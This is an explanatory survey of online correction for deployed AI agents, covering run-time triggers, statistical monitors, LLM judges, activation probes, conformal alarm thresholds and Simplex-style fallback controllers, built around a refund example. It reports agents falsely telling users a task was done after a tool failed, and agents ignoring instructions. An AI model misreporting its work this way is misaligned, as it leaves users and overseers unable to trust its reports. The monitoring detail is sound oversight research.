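# Correcting the wrong decisions of deployed AI agents at run time

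## What is a decision failure, and what counts as correcting it online?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions one after another and observing their results. Examples include a customer-service program that looks up orders and pays refunds, a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a robot arm that sorts parcels. All of them sometimes choose wrongly during a task. Online correction means catching and repairing such a choice while the agent is in service, without retraining its model. The errors considered here are unintentional; an agent that tries to escape its supervisors needs different defences.

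The agent repeatedly observes something (a customer's message, a search result, a camera image), chooses an action and carries it out. Its policy, usually a trained neural network, is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. A language model on its own can only produce text, so an agent built on one needs software, called the harness, that supplies the model's prompt and tools, executes the actions it names and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, and the same is true of correcting one. The model is usually frozen, meaning its weights don't change during deployment, but the operator may be able to rewrite part of the harness in an afternoon.

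The record of one run, with every action and observation in order, is its trajectory. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, a study of coding agents at Meta that found misbehaviour in about 29% of production trajectories, describe the agent's next step as a random draw that depends on this record:

next reasoning and action ~ f( · | trajectory so far, new user message, m)

Here m stands for fixed material such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Under this formula, anything the agent misreads stays in the trajectory and keeps affecting its later choices. Text that someone adds from outside affects them too, so a short message can sometimes correct the agent. Because each step is sampled, the same agent in the same position may also choose well on a second try without help.

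### Bad decisions and other kinds of trouble

Suppose a customer returns an opened kettle that cost 60 euros. The retailer's house rules (the company's own rules, as opposed to the agent's trained policy) used to allow a full refund, but since the spring they deduct 20 euros for opened goods, so the customer is owed 40. The support agent searches the company's help pages, opens last year's version of the rules and prepares a refund of 60 euros, even though the current version was slightly lower in the same search results.

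This is a decision failure, meaning an action that was wrong given what the agent knew or could have looked up when it acted. The sum of 60 was right according to the page the agent had read, but the agent's mistake was to stop looking before it found the new rule. If the retailer had never published that rule, 60 would have been a reasonable choice and the retailer would have been at fault.

Whether a decision is a failure does not depend on its outcome. If the payment system happens to cap this refund at 40, the customer gets the right sum, but the agent's decision is just as bad. Likewise, the agent decides well if it correctly sends 40, even if the bank then loses the transfer. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) states that "a good outcome is not the same as a good decision", because the outcome also depends on uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control.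 Decision researchers call confusing the two outcome bias, and *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) applies this idea to agents that write lessons from their own runs.

A tool failure is different from a decision failure. Suppose the agent requests a customer's order record and the tool returns another customer's record with a success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term silent failure for a response like this, which has a success status but does not answer the request. *UniACE* (2026) similarly distinguishes decision-level failures, such as reasoning errors and invalid tool calls, from execution-level failures, such as timeouts and exceeded step limits. The distinction can blur if the wrong customer's name is at the top of the record and the agent carries on anyway, because both the tool and the agent have then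 failed.

Some tasks are impossible for any agent to complete. When a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic's engineers more often suspect a broken task than an incapable agent. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 872 benchmark conversations in which a language model played the customer, and found that the simulated customer made an error critical to the task in 244 of them (28.0%). *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sorted 39 failed runs of a GPT-4o retail agent by root cause. A third failed because information from the user was missing, 5.1% because the agent had no tool for the request, and 2.6% because of a system fault. The missing-information runs are hard to classify, because an agent that could have asked and did not has arguably made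 a decision failure. Still, a set of failed runs used to test a correction method will include a fair number that no correction could have saved.

Some mistakes, by contrast, do no harm. An agent that opens the old returns page, notices the date and searches again needs no help. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, does not count such self-corrected mistakes as failures. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "error" only for a problematic step and "failure" only for the final outcome. A decision failure is a single step, so a run can contain one and still end well.

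### When the refund can still come right

Before the tool call goes out, the correction is to change one number. Afterwards, the retailer can ask for 20 euros back, but the customer has already seen the money and the confirmation e-mail. Once the case is closed, the retailer can still make sure that the agent reads the current page for the next customer with an opened kettle.

Early correction helps a lot when actions have effects that later repair cannot remove. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, built small workflows much like the refund case and planted one bad decision in each of 72 of the 96 runs, such as an update to the wrong order or a skipped policy check. Every order update left a permanent audit record, so they scored separately whether the final state was correct and whether the agent had avoided unsafe operations. Repair after the final evaluation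 raised the share of runs with a correct final state from 25.0% to 99.0%, but the share without an unsafe operation stayed at 50.0%. Letting the system interrupt the agent mid-run raised that second share to 87.5%. The detector caught all 72 faulty runs and flagged none of the 24 clean ones, so the gain is probably closer to the upper limit than to what an ordinary deployment would achieve.

The time available to correct a wrong decision can be short. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half were past recovery by about step 12, and only by about step 16 had half shown any outward sign of trouble. In the typical failure, then, the signs appeared after the run was past recovery. "Past recovery" means that the annotators saw no later recovery in that run, so timely outside help might have saved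 some of them. The models date mostly from 2025, and newer ones may have different step counts.

### The five stages of a correction

A complete online correction has five stages: notice that something is wrong, decide whether to act, intervene, check the result, and keep or discard the lesson. Many systems lack one or more of these. Wang and colleagues' scheme, for example, covers monitoring, detection, locating the cause, and resolution, but has no separate phase for deciding whether to act or for learning. *Sentry*, by Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), is a software layer that runs alongside a language-model agent and has all five stages.

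Noticing a wrong decision requires a trigger, the signal or test that starts a correction. In the refund example, the trigger could be a line of code that compares the amount with the current rule. Sentry checks that each proposed action has the required format, then checks the last five rounds of reasoning, action and observation for loops, stalls and unsupported claims. For the second check it uses an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether something is wrong. A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires on a run that was going well.

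Even when an alarm is correct, intervening may be the wrong choice, because the agent may be about to recover and an interruption may disrupt it. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Ji and colleagues found that intervening without first checking whether it was needed lowered the agent's average reward from 0.170 to 0.136.

An intervention is any change to a run that comes from outside the agent's decision process. The mildest form is guidance, which only adds text to what the agent reads, such as "The returns rule changed in spring, so check the current page." A stronger form changes a value in the agent's call before it is sent, such as replacing 60 with 40. Rollback restores the agent's history, and where possible the outside world, to an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint, so the agent can try again from there.

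Checking whether a correction worked is difficult. Sentry watches up to ten further rounds and counts the failure as resolved if the faulty pattern has stopped and the agent is making progress again. It has no access to the task's final score, so an agent that stops looping and then buys the wrong product would still count as resolved. Agents can also recover by chance. Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the moment of intervention and let one copy of each continue unaided; by Sentry's own test, 33.5% of these copies recovered. A fair trial therefore needs a resampling control, a rerun from the same point without any correction, to show how often the agent would have recovered anyway. The method can then be described by its recovery rate, the share of runs that would have failed but succeed with the intervention, and its disruption rate, the share that would have succeeded but fail with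 it.

Sentry writes a lesson only after a recovery that passed its check, and stores it in a playbook, a collection of lessons from earlier runs. The agent doesn't see the playbook until a similar failure occurs. This caution makes sense because a lesson drawn from a chance failure can mislead an agent. Nakayashiki had eleven models write lessons from a scripted run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. With such a lesson in memory, the models picked the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs, even though they could also see the full reliability log, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. The worlds were synthetic and about half of the models showed little or no effect, but a retail agent could make a similar mistake. If the bank lost a correct transfer of 40 euros, the agent might conclude that it should stop refunding 40 euros.

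The basic arrangement is older than language-model agents. Control engineers paired a high-performing but unproven controller with a conservative one that takes over when there is danger. Zhou, Gao and colleagues trace their design in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) to one such arrangement, the Simplex architecture. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards, added the shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Language models then made it possible to criticise a decision in words. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method that *MAS-Gate* (2026) uses as a baseline, the same model comments on its answer and revises it. In Reflexion, also from 2023 and listed by Nakayashiki as a forerunner, an agent writes a reflection after a failed attempt and reads it before later ones.

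### Why operators do not simply retrain

Many operators cannot change the model itself, because they rent it through another company's interface and never hold its weights. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, designs a monitor for this situation but concedes that the network's internal activations would be a better signal for anyone who has the weights. Zhou and colleagues do repair a control policy, using the moments when the safety controller took over as new training data, but their method requires being able to read and adjust the policy's parameters.

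Retraining is also slow compared with the events it has to keep up with. A retrained model is in effect a new model that somebody has to test. Anthropic says teams with good automated tests can move to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. By then the 60 euros have already gone out. House rules also change again, and Wang and colleagues note that a language model cannot absorb new knowledge that emerges after training.

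Working out what went wrong takes time before any training begins. Annotators for Barke and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on each failed retail run, and 62.5 hours on 170 runs of various kinds. *MAS-Gate* lists eight H100s, Nvidia processors for data centres, for its experiments, which train a controller that selects interventions. Retraining the agents' own models would take additional computation.

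Repair can also damage what already works, so Zhou and colleagues constrain theirs to deviate as little as possible from the original policy. In the Meta study, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% of trajectories against 18.69%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.59% against 2.18%). This suggests that new weights can bring new faults along with improvements, though the evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model before and after retraining.

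Retraining can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues point out that a safety controller uses computing time whenever it steps in, and that frequent switching between controllers can itself cause erratic behaviour. A policy that seldom needs correcting reduces both problems. Retraining may well be the better answer to a fault that has recurred for months, if the operator has the weights, but it can't stop a refund that is about to go out.

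### What "low-cost" can refer to

Authors often call online correction "cheap", but they mean different things by it. Dubey's monitor takes less than a millisecond of computing time to check each step, while the repair, which rolls the agent back and reruns it, adds about one model call per run. Dubey estimates that having a second language model judge every step costs more than the agent itself.

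Delay has to be counted separately. *AgentTether* (2026), a system that diagnoses failed runs and guides the agent through a second attempt, reduced the number of agent turns and the total text processed, but users still had to wait for its auxiliary models to respond. Human attention may be the scarcest resource. If a retailer had an employee approve every refund, the employee would catch the 60-euro mistake with almost no computation, but the retailer would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

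Correction can spoil a run that was going well, and this is the easiest of its harms to overlook. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that critic models with high accuracy in offline tests can lower an agent's performance by up to 26 percentage points when they are allowed to intervene. Even a monitor that runs in microseconds does harm if it leads an agent to withhold correct refunds.

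## How is a wrong decision noticed in time?

A trigger has to flag the wrong decision before the 60 euros leave the retailer's account. Triggers differ mainly in what the operator has to supply: a written rule, a set of successful runs, a record of which past runs failed, a second language model, access to the agent's weights, or an employee's time.

Warning signs tend to be few and to come late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn was to the failure in completed failed runs from five benchmarks, ranging from customer-support chats to household tasks in a text world. Between 5% and 11% of the turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of them came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. A trigger that waits for an obvious sign will therefore often fire too late to prevent a loss.

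### Checks written in code

If the retailer can state a rule exactly, a few lines of code can test it, as in Sentry's format check. Dubey tried three other such checks on agents that collect figures with tools and report a total. The first recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received, the second confirms that the agent made every call the task requires, and the third tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. None of them needs training data or an alarm threshold.

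Dubey ran the agent at a sampling temperature of 0.2, which allows little randomness in the model's choice of words. Recomputing totals caught 60% of the failed runs, and adding the required-calls check raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at the failures in these runs, so a later batch of 120 runs, with the checks unchanged, is a fairer test. In that batch the figures were 54% and 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. On another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs.

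The total can't be checked until the agent states it, which is late. The check on tool results works earlier. It flagged 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the material the agent was reading, almost always within one step, and none of 1,825 healthy runs. The retailer can check refunds in time more easily, because code can inspect the amount in the agent's call before the payment system receives it.

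Checks miss errors that nobody wrote a rule for. Dubey also tested a rule that every sum of money an agent states must come from a tool result or arithmetic on tool results. That rule catches invented figures, but the refund of 60 euros would pass because 60 appeared on last year's page. The retailer needs a check that looks up the current returns rule, and someone has to keep that check up to date.

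In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules for the retail part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and applied them to 359 recorded runs. One rule required refunds to go to the original payment method or to the owner's gift card. The rules found violations in 19 of the 94 failed runs, so they missed about four fifths of the failures. They also found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, and in five of those the shop's own software had never flagged a problem. Scoring alarms by the outcome of the run would count these 21 as false alarms, though a retailer would probably want to know about them.

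### Monitors fitted on healthy runs

When nobody can write the rule, a monitor can still compare a run with healthy runs. Dubey's monitor (single-author preprint, August 2026) takes several measurements at every step: a numerical summary of the output text, the probability the model assigned to its own words, and data about the action, such as which tool the agent called and whether it returned an error. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next step's measurements. Most of this network is random and stays fixed, and fitting its last layer on healthy runs takes 1.7 seconds. The surprise at each step, z_t, is the gap between prediction and measurement, scaled by the usual gaps in healthy runs.

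One surprising step means little, and an agent that drifts off course slowly may never produce a very surprising one. Dubey therefore uses a cumulative-sum alarm, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection:

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + z_t - k), starting from S_0 = 0

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary surprise. Each step changes the sum by its surprise minus k, and the max keeps the sum from going below zero. Suppose k is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 2.5, and the surprises are 0.2, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6. The first step would give -0.3, so S_1 is 0. Then S_2 = 0 + 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.6, S_3 = 0.6 + 1.4 - 0.5 = 1.5, and S_4 = 1.5 + 1.6 - 0.5 = 2.6. The alarm fires at step 4, although the largest single surprise was only 1.6. With k = 1, the sum would have reached only 1.1 by then, so a larger k reduces false alarms but also delays true ones.

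Dubey keeps a separate sum for each group of measurements and compares the largest with a threshold, because an average over all the measurements would hide a change in only a few. Dubey sets the threshold using healthy runs held back from the fitting, just high enough that only a chosen share of those runs, say 5%, ever cross it.

The tests covered 2,823 runs over 25 datasets, three agent frameworks, three small local models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the dataset, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, and 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal on four of the five datasets that had them. It caught 0% to 20% of the runs in which the agent had received the wrong document. The kettle refund resembles this last group, because an agent that reads last year's page and carries on behaves just like one that reads the current page.

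Dubey had planted those failures. On 11 failures that arose by themselves in 30 runs at a high temperature, the monitor ranked failed runs no better than chance and caught one of three invented figures. Seven of the 11 were runs that broke off without an answer, and five lines of code that test for an empty last step caught all seven. The monitor is worse than the checks at catching failures that a rule can express. In the direct comparison, on the same runs at temperature 0.2, it caught 54% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 healthy runs (17%).

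The monitor stops working when the agent's model changes. Dubey fitted it on runs of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planted faults. Its AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one) was 0.527, where 0.5 is guessing. It also raised the alarm on 75% of the healthy runs. Refitting it on Llama's healthy runs increased the AUROC to 0.885. The monitor measures how far a run is from the healthy runs it was fitted on, and a different model words its output and moves through a task differently, so even its healthy runs are far from the original ones. Refitting takes seconds, but somebody first has to collect healthy runs of the new model (Dubey needed at least 15) and check that they are healthy. A retailer that rents its model should expect this work after every update by the provider. The deterministic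 checks needed no refitting, because a correct total is the same for any model.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, also trains on good runs only, 5,752 of them, but brings in the task as well. One network compresses the task description into a list of 128 numbers, and another does the same for the sequence of steps. Training pulls the two lists together when run and task match and pushes them apart when they do not, and it also requires the second network to rebuild the steps from its 128 numbers. A run looks suspicious if it doesn't fit its task or if the rebuilding goes badly. Either criterion alone gave an F1 score of 0.75 or 0.82, and the two together gave 0.92. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of failures caught.)

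The faults planted in Advani's main test are rather obvious. GPT-5 inserted one to three out-of-place steps into good runs, such as a search for new apps in the middle of changing a phone contract. F1 was 0.88 on one source of runs and 0.94 on the other. It was 0.96 for runs of up to five steps and 0.87 for runs of more than ten. On two outside collections of real failures, recall was 0.86 and 0.92, but those collections contain no runs without failures, so an alarm that always fires would have scored 1.00.

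### Scorers trained on past outcomes

An operator who knows how past runs ended can train a network to predict failure from the beginning of a run. The obvious method, labeling every partial run with its final outcome, adds a lot of noise to the training data because the first steps of a run that later fails often look exactly like those of a run that succeeds.

Baidya and colleagues deal with this by letting the training find the turns that matter. Their network gives each turn k a risk score s_k and a weight π_k, where the weights of a run add up to one, and it has to match the outcome of the whole run with the weighted sum

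r = π_1 s_1 + π_2 s_2 + ... + π_T s_T

To get this sum right, the network has to give more weight to the turns that distinguish failed runs from successful ones, and nobody has to label individual turns. The weights depend on the complete run, so another network learns to estimate them from the part seen so far. The best accuracy rose from 69.5% with the obvious method to 81.3% on customer-support conversations, and from 92.5% to 94.6% on the household tasks in ALFWorld. The operator can also adjust a single setting to favour earlier or more accurate alarms without retraining anything.

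Huang and colleagues' PrefixGuard records the action, tool, arguments, result and status of each step in an agent's run. After every step, a recurrent network updates the estimated probability that the run will fail within the next H steps. When the alarm threshold was set so that 10% of successful runs triggered false alarms, PrefixGuard caught an average of 93% of failures on τ²-Bench and 56% on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, across several values of H.

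The choice of H affects how many failures PrefixGuard catches and how early it warns the operator. On τ²-Bench with H = 3, it caught 99.7% of the failures, but on average only 16.5% of the run remained at the first alarm, or two to three steps of a typical 15-step run. With no limit on H, it caught 87.8%, with 55.3% of the run remaining. The first setting could be enough for a retailer that pays refunds in the last step or two. If the agent may do something irreversible halfway through, only the second is of much use.

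Huang and colleagues also condense the histories into a map of 5 to 32 states on average, which lets an engineer trace how a run reached its alarm. In one failed telephone-support run of 20 steps, the alarm came at step 13. The agent had called a tool that did not exist and then kept repeating repairs without ever changing the phone's network mode.

Every task in their test set also occurred in the training set, and they did not measure performance on new tasks or new agents. A scorer could well misjudge runs after a new house rule, because the 60-euro refund was rewarded in the runs recorded before the spring. Predicting that a run will fail also differs from finding a wrong decision. If the customer wants something no tool can provide, a good scorer will correctly flag the run, but there will be no wrong decision to correct.

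### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs neither rules nor past runs, and it can flag problems that nobody foresaw. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 labelled prompts. It caught 55% of the failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the healthy cases. The monitor caught 54% in the comparison with checks, but that comparison used a different set of runs, so the two figures are weak evidence of which is better.

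More interesting is that the two missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had abandoned its goal, and only 18% of those with corrupted context, while on the same dataset the monitor caught all of the corrupted ones. A likely explanation is that the judge goes by meaning. An agent that has switched to another task visibly contradicts the user's request, whereas corrupted material can still read plausibly. The monitor ignores meaning and reacts to unusual measurements, which corruption can produce even when the text seems fine. (On other datasets, where the corruption left the measurements almost unchanged, the monitor missed it too.)

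This suggests running the lightweight monitor all the time and calling the judge only in doubtful cases. Dubey simulated this arrangement, first assuming a judge that catches 90% of failures with a 2% false-alarm rate. It kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would have given. That share fell to 43% when the simulation used the real judge's measured rates.

A stronger model is not necessarily a good judge. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no special training for the task, whether runs would fail within three steps. On two of four benchmarks, its ranking was close to chance. The test is a little unfair to an untrained model because it also requires guessing when the run will end, which a trained scorer can learn from past runs.

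Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, tested judges on a task closer to what correction needs. After each step of a run by several cooperating agents, the judge reads the run so far and must choose "continue" or "alarm". If it chooses "alarm", it must also name the step that went wrong and the agent responsible. The target is the decisive error, which they define as the earliest step where a correction could still have turned the failure into a success. Their dataset has about 2,300 runs in mathematics, coding and general tasks such as web research. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and language models voted on which step was decisive. They made the others by planting an error in a successful run and letting the system continue from there.

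They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for this task in two stages. The first stage uses pairs of prompts from the same run, one cut just before the decisive error and one just after. The two prompts differ by one turn but have opposite correct verdicts, so the model has to learn what that turn changes. In the second stage, the model gets a higher reward the closer the error step it predicts is to the actual one.

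The trained model reached an F1 of 66.4 out of 100 on naming the exact step, compared with 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best commercial judge, and 21.1 for the same small model before training. The difference in false alarms was even larger, with the trained model interrupting 2.4% of the safe runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 43.2%. An untrained judge that must give a verdict at every step has many chances to find fault with a run that is going well.

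An operator should expect a higher false-alarm rate than 2.4%, for two reasons. First, the safe runs were filtered to remove any with an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its sub-goal. Real successful runs contain plenty of mistakes that the agent later repairs, and an auditor that was never exposed to such mistakes may well flag them. Second, the planted errors in the test set were produced by the same procedure as those in training. On Who&When, an outside collection of failed runs, the auditor identified the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1, but that collection has no successful runs on which to count false alarms. Even on the auditor's own dataset, its F1 was only 48.7 on general tasks, compared with almost 80 in mathematics and coding.

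Dubey also ran the statistical monitor on this dataset. It ranked runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would catch. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive error, too soon for the monitor's sum to build up.

### The model's activations and its confidence

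An operator who holds the weights can read the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, and feed them to a small classifier called a probe. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built to detect cases where the agent cannot open a required file, uses another source or guesses, and then reports that it has done the task as asked. The paper treats this as a mismatch between the report and the record, and does not assume that the agent intends to deceive.

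The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the first step (which reflect the original task), a weighted average over the latest two or three steps, and the activations at the current step. It was trained and tested on 3,210 runs of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, while the best LLM judge, which was given the full trajectory and the generated files, reached at most 0.844. In one model the estimated risk was high from early on, and in the other two it rose during the run, so in principle the probe can give a warning before the agent writes its report.

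Part of this score may come from the probe detecting failed tools rather than false reports. Every false report in the data comes from an environment where the researchers had made the file or source unavailable, and many of the honest runs come from environments where everything worked, so a probe that detected only tool failures would already score fairly well.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections. When the risk exceeds 0.5, the harness prompts the agent to review whether its evidence supports its progress, whether a tool has failed, and whether it has to disclose a substitute source. The agent does a similar review before its final report. Under a prompt that pressed the agent to finish the task, false reports fell from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B. An instruction to report failures honestly achieved a good part of this reduction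 without the probe, lowering the rates to 37.7% and 33.1%. Combining the instruction and the probe lowered them to 14.0% and 9.8%. Across all six combinations of model and prompt, false reports fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points.

These comparisons are between the whole procedure and prompts alone, so they don't show how much the probe contributed. Reviewing every run at fixed points might have worked as well. The correction also fixes only the report. The customer would learn that there has been no refund, which is better than a false confirmation, but would still be waiting for 40 euros.

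A simpler internal signal is the model's own uncertainty. The harness can ask the agent how confident it is, compute uncertainty from the probabilities of the words it produced, or run the same step several times and see whether the answers agree. Word probabilities have done poorly at detecting wrong decisions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an alarm based on them scored 14.1 on identifying the decisive step, while the same model used as an untrained judge scored 21.1. When Dubey removed word probabilities from the monitor's measurements, its AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places. Stated confidence depends on how well the agent can assess itself, and Baidya and colleagues note that this ability can be worse in weaker models. An agent that has just read a clear but outdated returns page also has little reason to be unsure, so its uncertainty may not reveal the mistake.

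### People

Employees and customers can notice wrong decisions by using knowledge that isn't in the trajectory. A shop assistant may remember that the returns rule changed in the spring. A customer who receives too little will write in, but one who receives 20 euros too much probably won't.

People also tend to look at the wrong part of the run. Xu and colleagues observe that users increasingly rely on the agent's final report and do not read the steps behind it. An employee who reads "Refund of 60 euros issued in line with our returns policy" has no reason to look further. Reading the whole run for every customer takes too long, so in practice people mostly review runs that an automatic trigger has flagged. How well they use their time then depends on what share of those flags are right.

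### How many alarms are right

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 1,000 cases and 100 of them are going to fail. A monitor that catches 54% of failures and raises false alarms on 17% of healthy runs would raise 54 correct alarms and, because 900 runs are healthy, 153 false ones. Only 26% of its 207 alarms would be correct. Annotators in the AgentRx study spent 20 minutes on a failed retail run. If an employee spent that long on each alarm, checking them all would take 69 hours. A quick look would take less time, but about three quarters of that time would still go to runs that needed no correction.

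The same arithmetic applies to the other triggers. Advani's system reached a precision of 0.94 on a test set in which almost half the runs were faulty. That corresponds to false alarms on roughly 4.9% of healthy runs. If one run in ten were faulty, the precision would drop to about two thirds.

| Trigger | Right alarms (100 failing runs) | Wrong alarms (900 healthy runs) | Share of alarms that are right |
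|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor (Dubey) | 54 | 153 | 26% |
| LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Dubey) | 55 | 47 | 54% |
| Checks, later batch (Dubey) | 93 | 0 | 100% |
| Fit with task and healthy runs (Advani) | 91 | 44 | 67% |
| Outcome-trained scorer, τ²-Bench, H = 3 (Huang and colleagues) | 100 | 111 | 47% |
| Trained 7B auditor, exact step (Zhang and colleagues) | 60 | 22 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as auditor, exact step (Zhang and colleagues) | 54 | 389 | 12% |

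The rows come from different tasks and failures, so the methods can't be ranked from them. The checks raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, but at 95% confidence their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%, which would mean about 41 false alarms among the 900.

Zhang and colleagues consider an auditor deployable if it interrupts at most 20% of safe runs and places at least half of its alarms on the right step. If one run in ten fails, an auditor could meet this standard while interrupting 180 safe runs out of every 1,000 runs and placing only 50 alarms on the right step. That seems far too lenient for a shop that wants to issue refunds without frequent interruptions.

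A second check can remove most of the wrong alarms. If the retailer passed the monitor's 207 alarms to the judge, and the two made their mistakes independently, about 8 of the 153 wrong alarms would remain, along with about 30 of the 54 right ones. Since the monitor and the judge are good at catching different failures, the number of right alarms left would probably be lower. The harm from a wrong alarm depends on what it triggers. Looking up the returns page again takes the agent a moment, whereas stopping a correct refund annoys a customer. Even accurate alarms can lower an agent's success rate once something acts on them.

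### Alarms with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A monitor that judges every step has many chances to be wrong. If each step of a run with no wrong decisions carried an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, a run of 20 steps would have a 64% risk of at least one, so a useful guarantee about false alarms has to cover the whole run.

Conformal prediction can set a threshold that limits false alarms on successful runs, without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Huang and colleagues use it for PrefixGuard. The operator takes successful runs that were not used in training and records the highest score each one reached. With 99 such runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold goes just above the 90th lowest of these scores. If the next successful run is drawn in the same way as the 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the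 chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 10%.

The promise holds on average over many such calibrations but need not hold for a particular one, so an operator who calibrates only once may keep exceeding the promised rate. On τ²-Bench, PrefixGuard exceeded the promised 10% in all 18 training runs, with average rates between 10.8% and 13.1% depending on H. All 18 used the same 718 successful runs for calibration and the same 718 for testing, and with samples of that size, a deviation of one or two percentage points is ordinary chance variation.

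Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, offer a stricter promise, and their method works on top of any judge or scorer that gives a number at each step. They compare two explanations of the scores so far:

M_t = (probability of these scores if the run will fail) / (probability of these scores if it will succeed)

If both probabilities were known exactly, Ville's inequality would give the threshold. In a successful run, the chance that M_t ever reaches 1/α would be at most α, however long the run lasted. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5%, the alarm would fire once the scores were 20 times as probable under failure as under success. In a failing run, this ratio also grows fastest, on a logarithmic scale, among all tests with the same kind of guarantee against false alarms.

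The two probabilities are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio with a simple classifier trained on past runs with known outcomes. They then set the threshold on a separate batch of successful runs, so that errors in the estimate can't break the false-alarm guarantee. The operator chooses the permitted false-alarm rate α and the maximum risk δ that an unlucky calibration batch lets the actual rate exceed α. Calibration needs at least ln δ / ln(1 - α) successful runs, which is 59 if both α and δ are 5%, and 299 if α is lowered to 1%. With fewer runs, the method meets the guarantee only by never raising an alarm.

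That extreme case illustrates the main limit of such guarantees. They bound only the false alarms, and the number of failures caught still depends on the quality of the underlying score. An operator who cares more about missed failures can reverse the test to bound those instead, but the number of false alarms is then unknown.

Researchers have applied the idea to related problems. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses it to locate the error. The method returns a stretch of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, so an automatic rollback has a point to return to. For robots, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets thresholds on failure scores in much the same way.

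All of these methods assume that future runs resemble the ones used for calibration. A new model or a new house rule breaks that assumption. With both numbers at 5%, the retailer would need 59 successful runs under the spring rule before it could rely on the alarm again.

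## How can a wrong action be replaced before it is carried out?

If an alarm fires before the refund call reaches the payment system, the harness can hold the call back and send a different one. Control engineers have handled the same problem in machines since at least the 1990s, and the rule systems that now guard tool calls resemble their methods. Machines are harder to correct in one respect, because a moving car can't pause while someone considers its next action.

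### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1999, pairs an unproven controller with a trusted one that takes over when the system is in danger. Today the unproven controller is often a trained neural network.

Zhou and colleagues built such a pair for a simulated car. Their software goes through up to three steps before each action:

1. It simulates the trained policy some way ahead with a mathematical model of the car. If the simulated car stays safe, the proposed action goes through.
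2. Otherwise, the safety controller looks for later actions that would keep the car safe even after the proposed one. If it finds some, the proposed action still goes through.
3. If it finds none, it drops the proposed action, searches for a safe sequence from the car's current position and carries out the first action of that sequence.

In the test, the car drove around a roundabout with a patch of ice. With the trained policy alone, the car slid out of its lane and stayed out. With the safety controller added, it returned to the lane, but the ride became slow and uneven. The trained policy is unchanged when it regains control, so it can soon repeat its mistake and cause another switch.

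Zhou and colleagues also derive an upper limit for the performance this can cost. Each step costs between 0 and 1, a run has H steps, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that the safety controller steps in at least once, twice and three times:

extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H - 1) + ε₃H(H - 1)/2

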